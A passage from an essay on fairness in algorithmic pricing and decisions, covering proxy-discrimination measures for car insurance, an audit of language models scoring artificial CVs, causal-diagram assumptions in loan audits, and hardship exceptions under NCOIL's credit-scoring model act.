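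A luck egalitarian may find the adjusted comparison too lenient. It allows higher prices where local losses are higher, so a careful driver may have to pay for her neighbours' crashes.

### Splitting the gap

Huang and Hooker next tested whether local losses were partly acting as a proxy for race in the insurers' prices. They ran two regressions on each insurer's quotes. The first used local losses and the Chicago indicator, and the second added whether the area had a non-white majority. If the weight on losses changes between the two, the first weight included some of the association between race and price. The weight changed by 22% at one insurer, Farmers Automobile.

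To judge whether such a change could be due to chance, auditors usually treat the two weights, $\hat\phi$ and $\hat\phi'$, as independent and add their variances. The correct formula has another term:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi - \hat\phi') = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi') - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi, \hat\phi').$$

Both regressions use the same quotes, so a sample that makes one weight too high usually makes the other too high as well, and most of the error cancels in the difference. For Farmers Automobile, including the last term reduces the standard error from 0.0253 to 0.0022, which puts the change 12.6 standard errors from zero instead of 1.07. Across the 34 insurers, including it reduces the standard error by 92% on average.

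The standard error of a single weight also needs correcting. An insurer's software always quotes the same price for the same profile, so whatever the regression can't explain comes from pricing rules it leaves out, not from random noise as the usual formula assumes. The corrected errors for the racial gap ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones, so auditors can't just add a safety margin to the usual errors.

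With the usual formula for the change in weights, Huang and Hooker would have flagged none of the 34 insurers. With the corrected formula, the change was statistically significant at all 34. The correction affected only the confidence that each change was not due to chance, not its size. They flagged the 16 insurers where the change also exceeded 10%, the threshold they had chosen to exclude trivial changes, so they flagged an insurer at 10.2% but not one at 9.3%.

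But this test would not catch the car insurer's blind model. The blind price depends only on night trips, so adding shift work to a regression of price on trips leaves the weight on trips at 14.8. An auditor using the test would instead flag the full-cost price, where the weight falls from 14.8 to 10, although that price uses shift work openly and charges the true cost of each trip. She needs to run the regressions with and without shift work on claims instead of price. The weight then falls from 14.8 to 10 whatever the insurer charges, and she can check which of the two weights the insurer uses in its price.

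Lindholm and colleagues build costs into their measure of proxy discrimination. Let $\mu(x,d)$ be the expected cost of someone with features $x$ and circumstance $d$. They regard a price as free of proxy discrimination if it is a constant $c$ plus a weighted sum of these costs, with the same weights $v_d$ for everybody. The weights can't be negative or add up to more than 1. The measure is the squared distance from the insurer's price $\pi$ to the nearest price of this kind, as a share of the variance of $\pi$:

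$$\mathrm{PD}(\pi) = \frac{\min_{c,v} E\left[\left(\pi(x) - c - \sum_d v_d\,\mu(x,d)\right)^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(\pi(x))}.$$

For the blind price, the nearest proxy-free price is $130 + 10N$. The two differ by 4.8 for each trip above or below the average of eight, so the measure is $4.8^2/14.8^2$, or about 0.11. The paper also reports a simpler measure, the share of the variance in prices that lies between groups. The table applies both measures to four of the car insurer's possible prices.

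| Price | Proxy measure | Share of variance between jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Blind | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Averaged over shift work (Barry) | 0 | 0.64 |
| Distance from the type's average (Roemer) | 0.64 | 0 |

Barry's price scores perfectly on the first measure, and Roemer's does so on the second. Roemer's scores badly on the first because it deliberately charges shift workers and day workers different amounts for the same trips. The second measure gives the blind price and Barry's the same score. An auditor who picks a measure before the insurer has stated what it claims to do may therefore choose between Barry and Roemer without noticing.

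Lindholm and colleagues tried the proxy measure on a motor insurer's records, which contained 41,608 claims. The insurer asks customers for their ethnicity but does not use it in pricing. A blind price scored 0.00277, which means it typically differed from the nearest proxy-free price by about 5% of the standard deviation of prices. But the score was much higher for drivers aged about 20 in one ethnic group, which also had the highest claim rate. One rating factor, whose name the researchers disguised for commercial reasons, contributed most to the effect.

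An auditor can also compute the difference for each customer. At the car insurer, the blind model's price is about 34 higher than the proxy-free price for a shift worker with 15 night trips, and about 29 lower for a day worker with 2.

Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, look at slopes instead of distances. They split the effect of a feature on a blind price into a direct effect, through expected cost, and a proxy effect, through the model's guess about the person's circumstance. If $h(x)$ is the chance that someone with features $x$ works shifts, the proxy effect of a small change in $x$ is

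$$h'(x)\left[\mu(x,1) - \mu(x,0)\right].$$

In the car insurer's straight-line model, each night trip raises the chance by 0.08 and bad roads add 60 to the cost, so the proxy effect is 4.8 per trip. In a more flexible blind model, the proxy effect would differ from person to person. If trips follow a bell curve, it is about 13 per trip for someone who makes eight, because her job is hard to guess and each trip changes the guess a lot. It is about 0.25 per trip for someone who makes two, because he is almost certainly a day worker.

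Abootalebi and colleagues found only weak proxy effects for gender in two insurance datasets. In the second, changing one category in a customer's record typically moved the price by 9.6% of the average premium through the direct effect and by 0.24% through the proxy effect. One category predicted fewer claims but also indicated that the customer was more likely to be a woman, and the model associated being a woman with more claims. The direct effect therefore lowered the price while the proxy effect raised it, so a proxy can sometimes reduce a price difference.

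### CVs scored by language models

An auditor of a language model usually has no pricing formula to examine, so has to give the model realistic cases. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) used US population data to generate 60,884 artificial CVs for five occupations, so that gender, race, age, education and experience are related much as they are among real workers. They then had language models score applicants from 0 to 100 for a job. Some of the models read the CVs as images.

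They divided the effect of gender or race on the score into three parts. The *qualification path* runs through education and years of experience, the *proxy path* runs through the applicant's name and home state, and the remainder is the direct effect. They examined 120 cases, covering five occupations, three formats, two traits and four models for each format. A case can show more than one of the following patterns.

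| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the CV does not state the trait | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel out | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

In the six cases where effects cancelled out, an auditor who compared only the overall effect on scores would have found nothing wrong. In 8 of 20 comparisons, the direct effect was noticeably larger when the CV included a photograph.

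The 49 direct effects are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred the trait from other details and used it in their scores. But a model that reads a CV can respond only to what is on the page, so no direct effect would have remained if the researchers' variables had captured every detail. Their method merges categories when a variable has too many to analyse separately, and it may well have merged first names. Some of the "direct" effect could therefore be the effect of names, which belongs to the proxy path.

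The three counts of six are less certain than they look, because Yu and colleagues treated an effect as negligible whenever its confidence interval included zero. Huang and Hooker's third verdict is meant to prevent that mistake. A disparity that seems to run only through qualifications may also run partly through a proxy, with an effect too small to detect with these data.

Yu and colleagues did not test the method on models with a known bias, so it is unclear how often it identifies the right path. The models they audited, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are also old, so the counts may not hold for the systems employers use in late 2026.

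A luck egalitarian would also question whether education is a legitimate path. The path from gender to education to score carries only the differences in education that come from gender, not those that arise because one woman worked harder than another. By allowing this path, the audit therefore lets a circumstance affect the score. Barry could accept this, but Roemer would remove that effect. An employer may have a good job-related reason to want educated staff, but that does not make an applicant's schooling her own choice.

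Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is a moral and legal decision, and their method allows an auditor to change it. She could report the results twice, once with education as a permitted path and once with it as a forbidden one. If a model passes only when education is permitted, the employer would have to defend that classification openly.

### Testing the assumptions

Splitting a gap into causal paths requires a causal diagram, and an auditor with perfect data will still get the wrong answer if the diagram is wrong. Kareem and Çeliktaş demonstrated this with 10,000 artificial loan applicants modelled on Palestinian banking statistics. They measured the share of applicants whose decision would change if their gender changed along the disallowed paths only. In a version of the data with direct discrimination against women, the share was 43%. When they left the arrow from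 gender to the decision out of the diagram, the measured share fell to 1.2%, the same as in data without discrimination. Adding an unnecessary arrow instead raised it only slightly, from 43% to 44.5%.

In this experiment, drawing a doubtful arrow was much safer than leaving one out. The result also shows a weakness in letting firms commit to their own diagrams, because a lender could omit the incriminating arrow from its published diagram and then pass every audit based on it. The auditor must therefore be free to add arrows.

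*Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to doubt a causal diagram. It may lack an important cause, an arrow may point the wrong way, or people may disagree about what a variable represents, as they do about education. Better data can reduce some of this uncertainty but cannot settle a moral disagreement. When the researchers used three methods to infer a diagram from the same income data, paths relevant to fairness could be present, absent or unresolved, depending on the method.

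Zanna and colleagues want auditors to report such disagreement as a finding. An auditor would record her assumptions and omissions on a "causal card", keep other defensible diagrams open to discussion, and accept "undetermined" as a possible result. Institutions should act only as firmly as the evidence allows. This is sensible advice, but it could help a firm that wants to delay a remedy, because any diagram of a social process can be disputed. Zanna and colleagues say they do not want action to wait until all uncertainty has gone.

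The auditor can calculate how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to overturn her finding. Suppose the car insurer replies that a night trip costs 14.8, and that she estimated 10 only because she left something out. By the omitted-variable formula, leaving out a cause changes the estimated cost per trip by $\gamma\delta$, where $\gamma$ is the cause's effect on a driver's yearly cost and $\delta$ is how much the cause increases with each night trip among drivers in the same job. To lower the estimate from 14.8 to 10, $\gamma\delta$ would have to be −4.8.

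Perhaps half the drivers in each job have taken an advanced driving course. For the insurer's charge per night trip to be correct, the course would have to cut a driver's yearly cost by 60, as much as bad roads add. Drivers who took it would also have to make about three more night trips a month than others in the same job, which makes $\delta$ equal to 0.08. The insurer can check both figures. If the course cuts costs by only 20, a night trip really costs 11.6, and the insurer still overcharges by 3.2 per trip.

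Kareem and Çeliktaş did a similar test by adding a hidden cause of increasing strength to their data. Even at the greatest strength they tried, the lower end of the confidence interval was about 21%, well above their limit of 5%. But a stronger hidden cause could overturn the result, and an auditor needs to know about lending to judge whether one is plausible.

They also applied their measure to 1,000 German loan records and got 20%, while approval rates for men and women differed by 9 percentage points. They conclude that ordinary measures understate harm. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a count of changed decisions includes every decision that would change, while a difference between rates lets changes in opposite directions cancel out.

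### What an auditor can certify

An auditor can certify a limited statement of fact. Suppose the car insurer had said it would charge for night trips at cost, to within 1 dollar per trip. For the blind model, she could certify that each night trip added 14.8 dollars to the price and 10 dollars to expected claims in the quotes issued from January to June, so the insurer did not meet its stated standard. The certificate should name the model version, the circumstances she had data on and how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to reverse the verdict. If the insurer switched to $130 + 10N$, she could certify on the same terms that it had passed. She would need to repeat the audit whenever the insurer retrained the model.

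Passing the audit means that the insurer has kept its promise about the circumstances on its list. It does not allow the auditor to certify that drivers chose their night trips, because the remaining differences between drivers may come from a closed bus route or a lottery for extra shifts, which look the same as choice in the insurer's records.

She also can't certify that the insurer was right to follow Barry instead of Roemer. Passing the audit doesn't make the price lawful either, because the insurer might still have to justify it in court.

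If the insurer has never asked its customers about their jobs, and will not let the auditor ask them, the right verdict is "insufficient information". Huang and Hooker do not count that as a pass, and they would have the auditor collect more data. If this counted as a pass, an insurer could pass every audit by keeping no records of its customers' circumstances.

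## Letting people show that circumstance drove their conduct

An auditor working from the insurer's records cannot tell whether a driver made extra night trips because she wanted to or because her manager kept changing her shifts. The driver knows, and may have a rota to prove it. A statistical correction can't use what she knows, because it makes the same adjustment for everybody of her type. So the insurer could also let customers explain their behaviour, and lower the price for those who make a good case.

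Many US insurers already have to let customers show that circumstance drove how they borrowed and repaid. Since the early 1990s, car insurers have used *credit-based insurance scores*, which predict the cost of a customer's claims from her record of borrowing and repayment. A missed payment can lower the score whether she forgot the bill or was in hospital.

### What the credit-scoring rules require

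Many state rules follow the *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2025). It was written by the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers that drafts laws for states to copy. NCOIL adopted the act in 2002 and most recently readopted it in November 2025. At first, the exceptions for hardship were only in a drafting note, which gives guidance but carries less weight than the text. NCOIL moved them into the text in 2009, partly because of the economic crisis (PropertyCasualty360, 2009).

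The act requires insurers to make "reasonable exceptions" for customers whose credit has suffered directly from one of these "extraordinary life circumstances":

- a catastrophe declared by the federal or state government
- serious illness or injury, their own or an immediate family member's
- the death of a spouse, child or parent
- divorce, or an involuntary interruption of alimony or support payments
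- identity theft
- involuntary job loss that lasts three months or more
- military deployment overseas
- any other event that the insurer accepts

The customer must ask in writing. The insurer may require independent documents showing that the event happened, and evidence that it had a "direct and meaningful impact" on her credit. The insurer may also reject requests that arrive more than 60 days after she applied for or renewed the policy. It must tell customers that exceptions are available, and must reply within 30 days of receiving sufficient documents. The act gives a customer no new right to sue if the insurer refuses.

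States differ on how much an insurer must do. A Connecticut insurer that grants an exception must either ignore the credit information that the event affected or treat the customer's credit as neutral or better (Kaminski Leduc, 2025, *Connecticut Law on Using Credit History to Underwrite or Rate Personal Risk*). Illinois insurance law only requires an insurer to "review and consider" an exception (Illinois General Assembly, *Extraordinary life events*).

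Connecticut's first option is closer to what a luck egalitarian wants. Under it, years of late payments before a customer fell ill would still count against her. Neutral credit would excuse those payments too, and it would take away the advantage of a customer whose record was excellent until she fell ill.

A customer can't ask for an exception unless she knows that credit raised her price. The act therefore requires insurers to name up to four main reasons for the increase. "Poor credit history" is too vague, although a credit bureau's standard wording is acceptable. In Connecticut, the same notice must mention that she can ask for an exception. The reviewer also needs the authority to act on what she says. A reviewer who had to stick to the insurer's filed rates could only confirm that the computer had applied them correctly, so the act provides that granting an exception doesn't break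 any rating rule.

These rights cover only credit information, so they would not help a driver whose tracking device records night trips. The law professor Peter Kochenburger, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*, says consumers more generally lack rights over how insurers use AI in underwriting and claims.

The act does not require insurers to report how many exceptions customers request or receive, so it is hard to know how many people it helps. The Louisiana Department of Insurance's *Report on Insurers' Practice of Credit Scoring* (2012) provides some evidence on how many might have a reason to ask. It cites figures from Arkansas, where using credit raised premiums for 12% of the customers it applied to and lowered them for 39%. The figures do not show how many of the 12% had been through an event on the list.

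### Irresponsibility or misfortune

The sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied the debates behind these laws in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), drawing on more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings. Within a few years, most regulators had accepted that credit scores predict claims. Insurers thought this settled the matter, but regulators and legislators kept asking why the scores worked.

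One explanation for why people with lower credit scores claim more often on their car insurance was that careless people are careless with both their bills and their cars. Another was that poor people have lower scores and also claim more often, because they can't afford repairs. Arkansas's insurance commissioner, Jay Bradford, said that brokers advise better-off customers not to claim for damage of 400 to 700 dollars, while somebody on the minimum wage has to. Policymakers were generally willing to let insurers charge more for carelessness, but many were unwilling to let them do so for poverty. Both explanations fit the correlation, and policymakers mostly judged them by how plausible they sounded.

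Even the first explanation may not justify the higher price. The Louisiana report summarises a 2007 article in which Patrick Brockett and Linda Golden defended credit scoring by arguing that the same biological and psychological traits, such as sensation-seeking, lead to both poor credit and costly driving. If they are right, an insurer has more reason to trust the score. But a luck egalitarian who follows Roemer would treat an inborn trait as a circumstance, and so would have a new reason to object to the score.

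Policymakers also asked why people had poor scores. During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, some lenders cut their customers' credit limits. This lowered the scores of people who had not changed their behaviour, because they were now using a larger share of their limit. Fair Isaac, which produces credit scores, replied that customers could still control how much they owed. A Michigan legislator described his grandparents, who had little credit history because they had paid cash for everything. He thought it absurd to charge them more for choosing not to borrow.

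As Kiviat points out, some events on NCOIL's list also involve choices. People decide to divorce, and they join the armed forces knowing they may be sent abroad. Legislators excused these events because they saw nothing wrong with the choices involved. Their list is therefore closer to Eyal's proposal to hold people responsible only for culpable choices than to a test of whether the person had control.

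Some regulators have raised the same concern about devices that track when people drive, because the devices may penalise night-shift workers. The public also seems to want more than accurate prediction. In a national survey reported in Kiviat's *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Americans judged some kinds of data much fairer than others even after hearing that the data predict claims or defaults.

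### Having to prove a failing

To get an exception, a customer may have to tell a stranger about her divorce or her child's illness. Wolff (1998), in *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos*, argued that luck egalitarianism requires even more painful disclosures. He imagined someone who cannot find work when jobs are plentiful. To qualify for support, this person has to show that he had fewer opportunities than other people, which he can only do by admitting to himself that he lacks the talent for any of the jobs and then convincing an official of it.

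Wolff thought this would be shameful even in a society whose members all believed in equality. Fairness would then conflict with respect, and he took that conflict as a reason to prefer unconditional benefits.

Some luck egalitarians accept the conflict and say that fairness is only one value among several. Arneson replies that shame reduces a person's welfare, so a theory that aims at equal opportunity for welfare already gives a reason not to ask such questions. Firth (2013), in *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?*, objects that both replies concede Wolff's main point. She argues that shame depends on believing that one lacks a quality one needs to have value as a person. In an ideal egalitarian society, nobody would believe that a person's value depends on having marketable talents, so an untalented person would have nothing to be ashamed of.

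Firth's argument is persuasive about that society, but insurers' customers don't live in it. She limits her defence to the ideal case and to natural talents, and allows that people might still be ashamed of being lazy. In a later article, Wolff considered gentler ways to learn about a person's talents, such as sensitive interviews combined with counselling. He also warned that officials who apply an ideal theory without thinking about how it will affect people are likely to get things badly wrong.

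How humiliating a claim is depends on what the person has to prove. A redundancy letter records something an employer did, and few people would mind showing an insurer their rota. A customer who pays late because she reads badly and is afraid to open her post would find it much more humiliating to prove her reason, and no event on NCOIL's list covers her. The act spares most claimants the kind of shame Wolff described because it lists mostly respectable misfortunes, but this works partly by excluding people like her.

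### Who the exceptions miss

People in the worst situations may find it hardest to claim an exception. Pioneer State Mutual Insurance Company, in Michigan, asks for a credit report and independently verifiable documents, usually within 60 days of the policy's start. A recently divorced accountant can probably supply these, but someone who has just left hospital and has no fixed address may not be able to, even though her credit has probably suffered more. A standard form, such as the Oklahoma Insurance Department's *Extraordinary Life Circumstances Request Form* (2024), makes the request easier but doesn't help anyone find the documents.

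The exceptions also help people who suffer a sudden shock more than people who have been disadvantaged all their lives. The easiest way to prove that an event damaged someone's credit is to show a good record before it and a bad one after it. A person who has always been poor has no good years to point to, so her record may look like that of someone who never bothers to pay. NCOIL's members discussed how credit scoring disproportionately raises prices for poor and minority customers, but decided not to address this in the act. According to a federal study summarised in the Louisiana report, using the scores raised average predicted risk by 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics, and lowered it by 1.6% for non-Hispanic white people.

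A shift worker would face the same difficulty if the car insurer heard individual claims. If she moved from days to nights last year and her night trips rose from 4 a month to 12, she has good evidence that the job caused the increase. But if she has worked nights since she left school, she can't show how she would drive if she worked days, and people tend not to give claimants like her the benefit of the doubt.

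Some people will also abuse the rule. A customer who stopped paying her bills in January might blame a job she lost in March. The insurer can catch this by comparing dates, but an invented hardship is harder to detect if the insurer accepts a letter as proof. Language models have made convincing letters easy to write, so insurers will probably rely more on documents from employers and hospitals. That will stop some false claims, but honest customers whose employers won't cooperate will be unable to prove their hardship.

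### Hearing individuals or adjusting for groups

Suppose the car insurer has 10,000 customers and charges the distance price, which follows Roemer. This price divides customers into only two types, shift workers and day workers, so the 2,500 shift workers without a night bus pay 20 too much on average, and the 2,500 with one pay 20 too little.

The insurer could let drivers without a bus claim back 20 each and spread the cost over all its customers. Or it could use the addresses it already has to divide shift workers into two types. The table shows the average price for each kind of driver, excluding the cost of handling claims.

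| | No correction | Everyone without a bus claims | Half of them claim | Shift workers split into two types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bus, claims | – | 215 | 212.50 | – |
| No bus, does not claim | 230 | – | 232.50 | 210 |
| Shift worker with a bus | 190 | 195 | 192.50 | 210 |
| Day worker | 210 | 215 | 212.50 | 210 |

Even if everybody without a bus claims, they still pay 20 more than shift workers with one, because nobody writes in to say that their own price is too low. Kiviat found a similar imbalance in the credit debates, where policymakers excused bad luck but hardly questioned the discounts others got through good luck. When Oregon's voters looked likely to ban credit scoring in 2006, the insurance industry spent 5 million dollars on its campaign and won them over by arguing that people with good scores should not have to subsidise those with bad ones.

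If only half of the people without a bus make a claim, the others pay 2.50 more than they would if there were no exceptions. If each claim costs the insurer 25 to check, it spends more on checking than the 20 it gives back. Splitting the types is cheaper, reaches everyone and doesn't require anyone to disclose anything.

But that correction is accurate only on average. If a woman lives beside a bus stop but finishes work after the last bus, the insurer will put her in the wrong type, and only she can point out the mistake. Or suppose that managers give 50 of the shift workers extra night shifts, so that each makes six more trips a month and pays 60 more a year. The insurer can't put them in a separate type without finding out who they are. Hearing each claim makes sense here, since checking one costs 25 and the driver has 60 at stake. But genuine claimants are rare, so if just one in a hundred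 of the other 4,950 shift workers made a false claim and got away with it, about half of the exceptions would go to people who didn't qualify.

NCOIL's act uses both approaches for illness. Insurers may not count a debt against anyone if the credit report identifies it as a medical debt in collection, so patients don't have to ask for anything or prove anything. But if a patient pays the hospital by credit card and then falls behind on the card, the report won't identify the debt as medical, so she has to apply for an exception and explain her illness.

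Group correction suits decisions that involve small sums and common circumstances already on record, which includes most insurance pricing. It is also kinder when people would be ashamed to reveal the circumstance, even if the adjustment is rough. Letting individuals explain their circumstances is better when those circumstances are rare or the decision can do serious harm, such as refusing a mortgage or detaining someone before trial, where avoiding a mistake is well worth an hour of an official's time. It may also be the only option for some protected traits, because the law may stop an insurer from using a different formula for each ethnic group, but a customer can still explain what happened to her.

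The order matters when an organisation uses both. If the car insurer splits its types first, the 2,500 drivers without a bus don't need to write in, and its staff can spend their time on the 50 with extra shifts.
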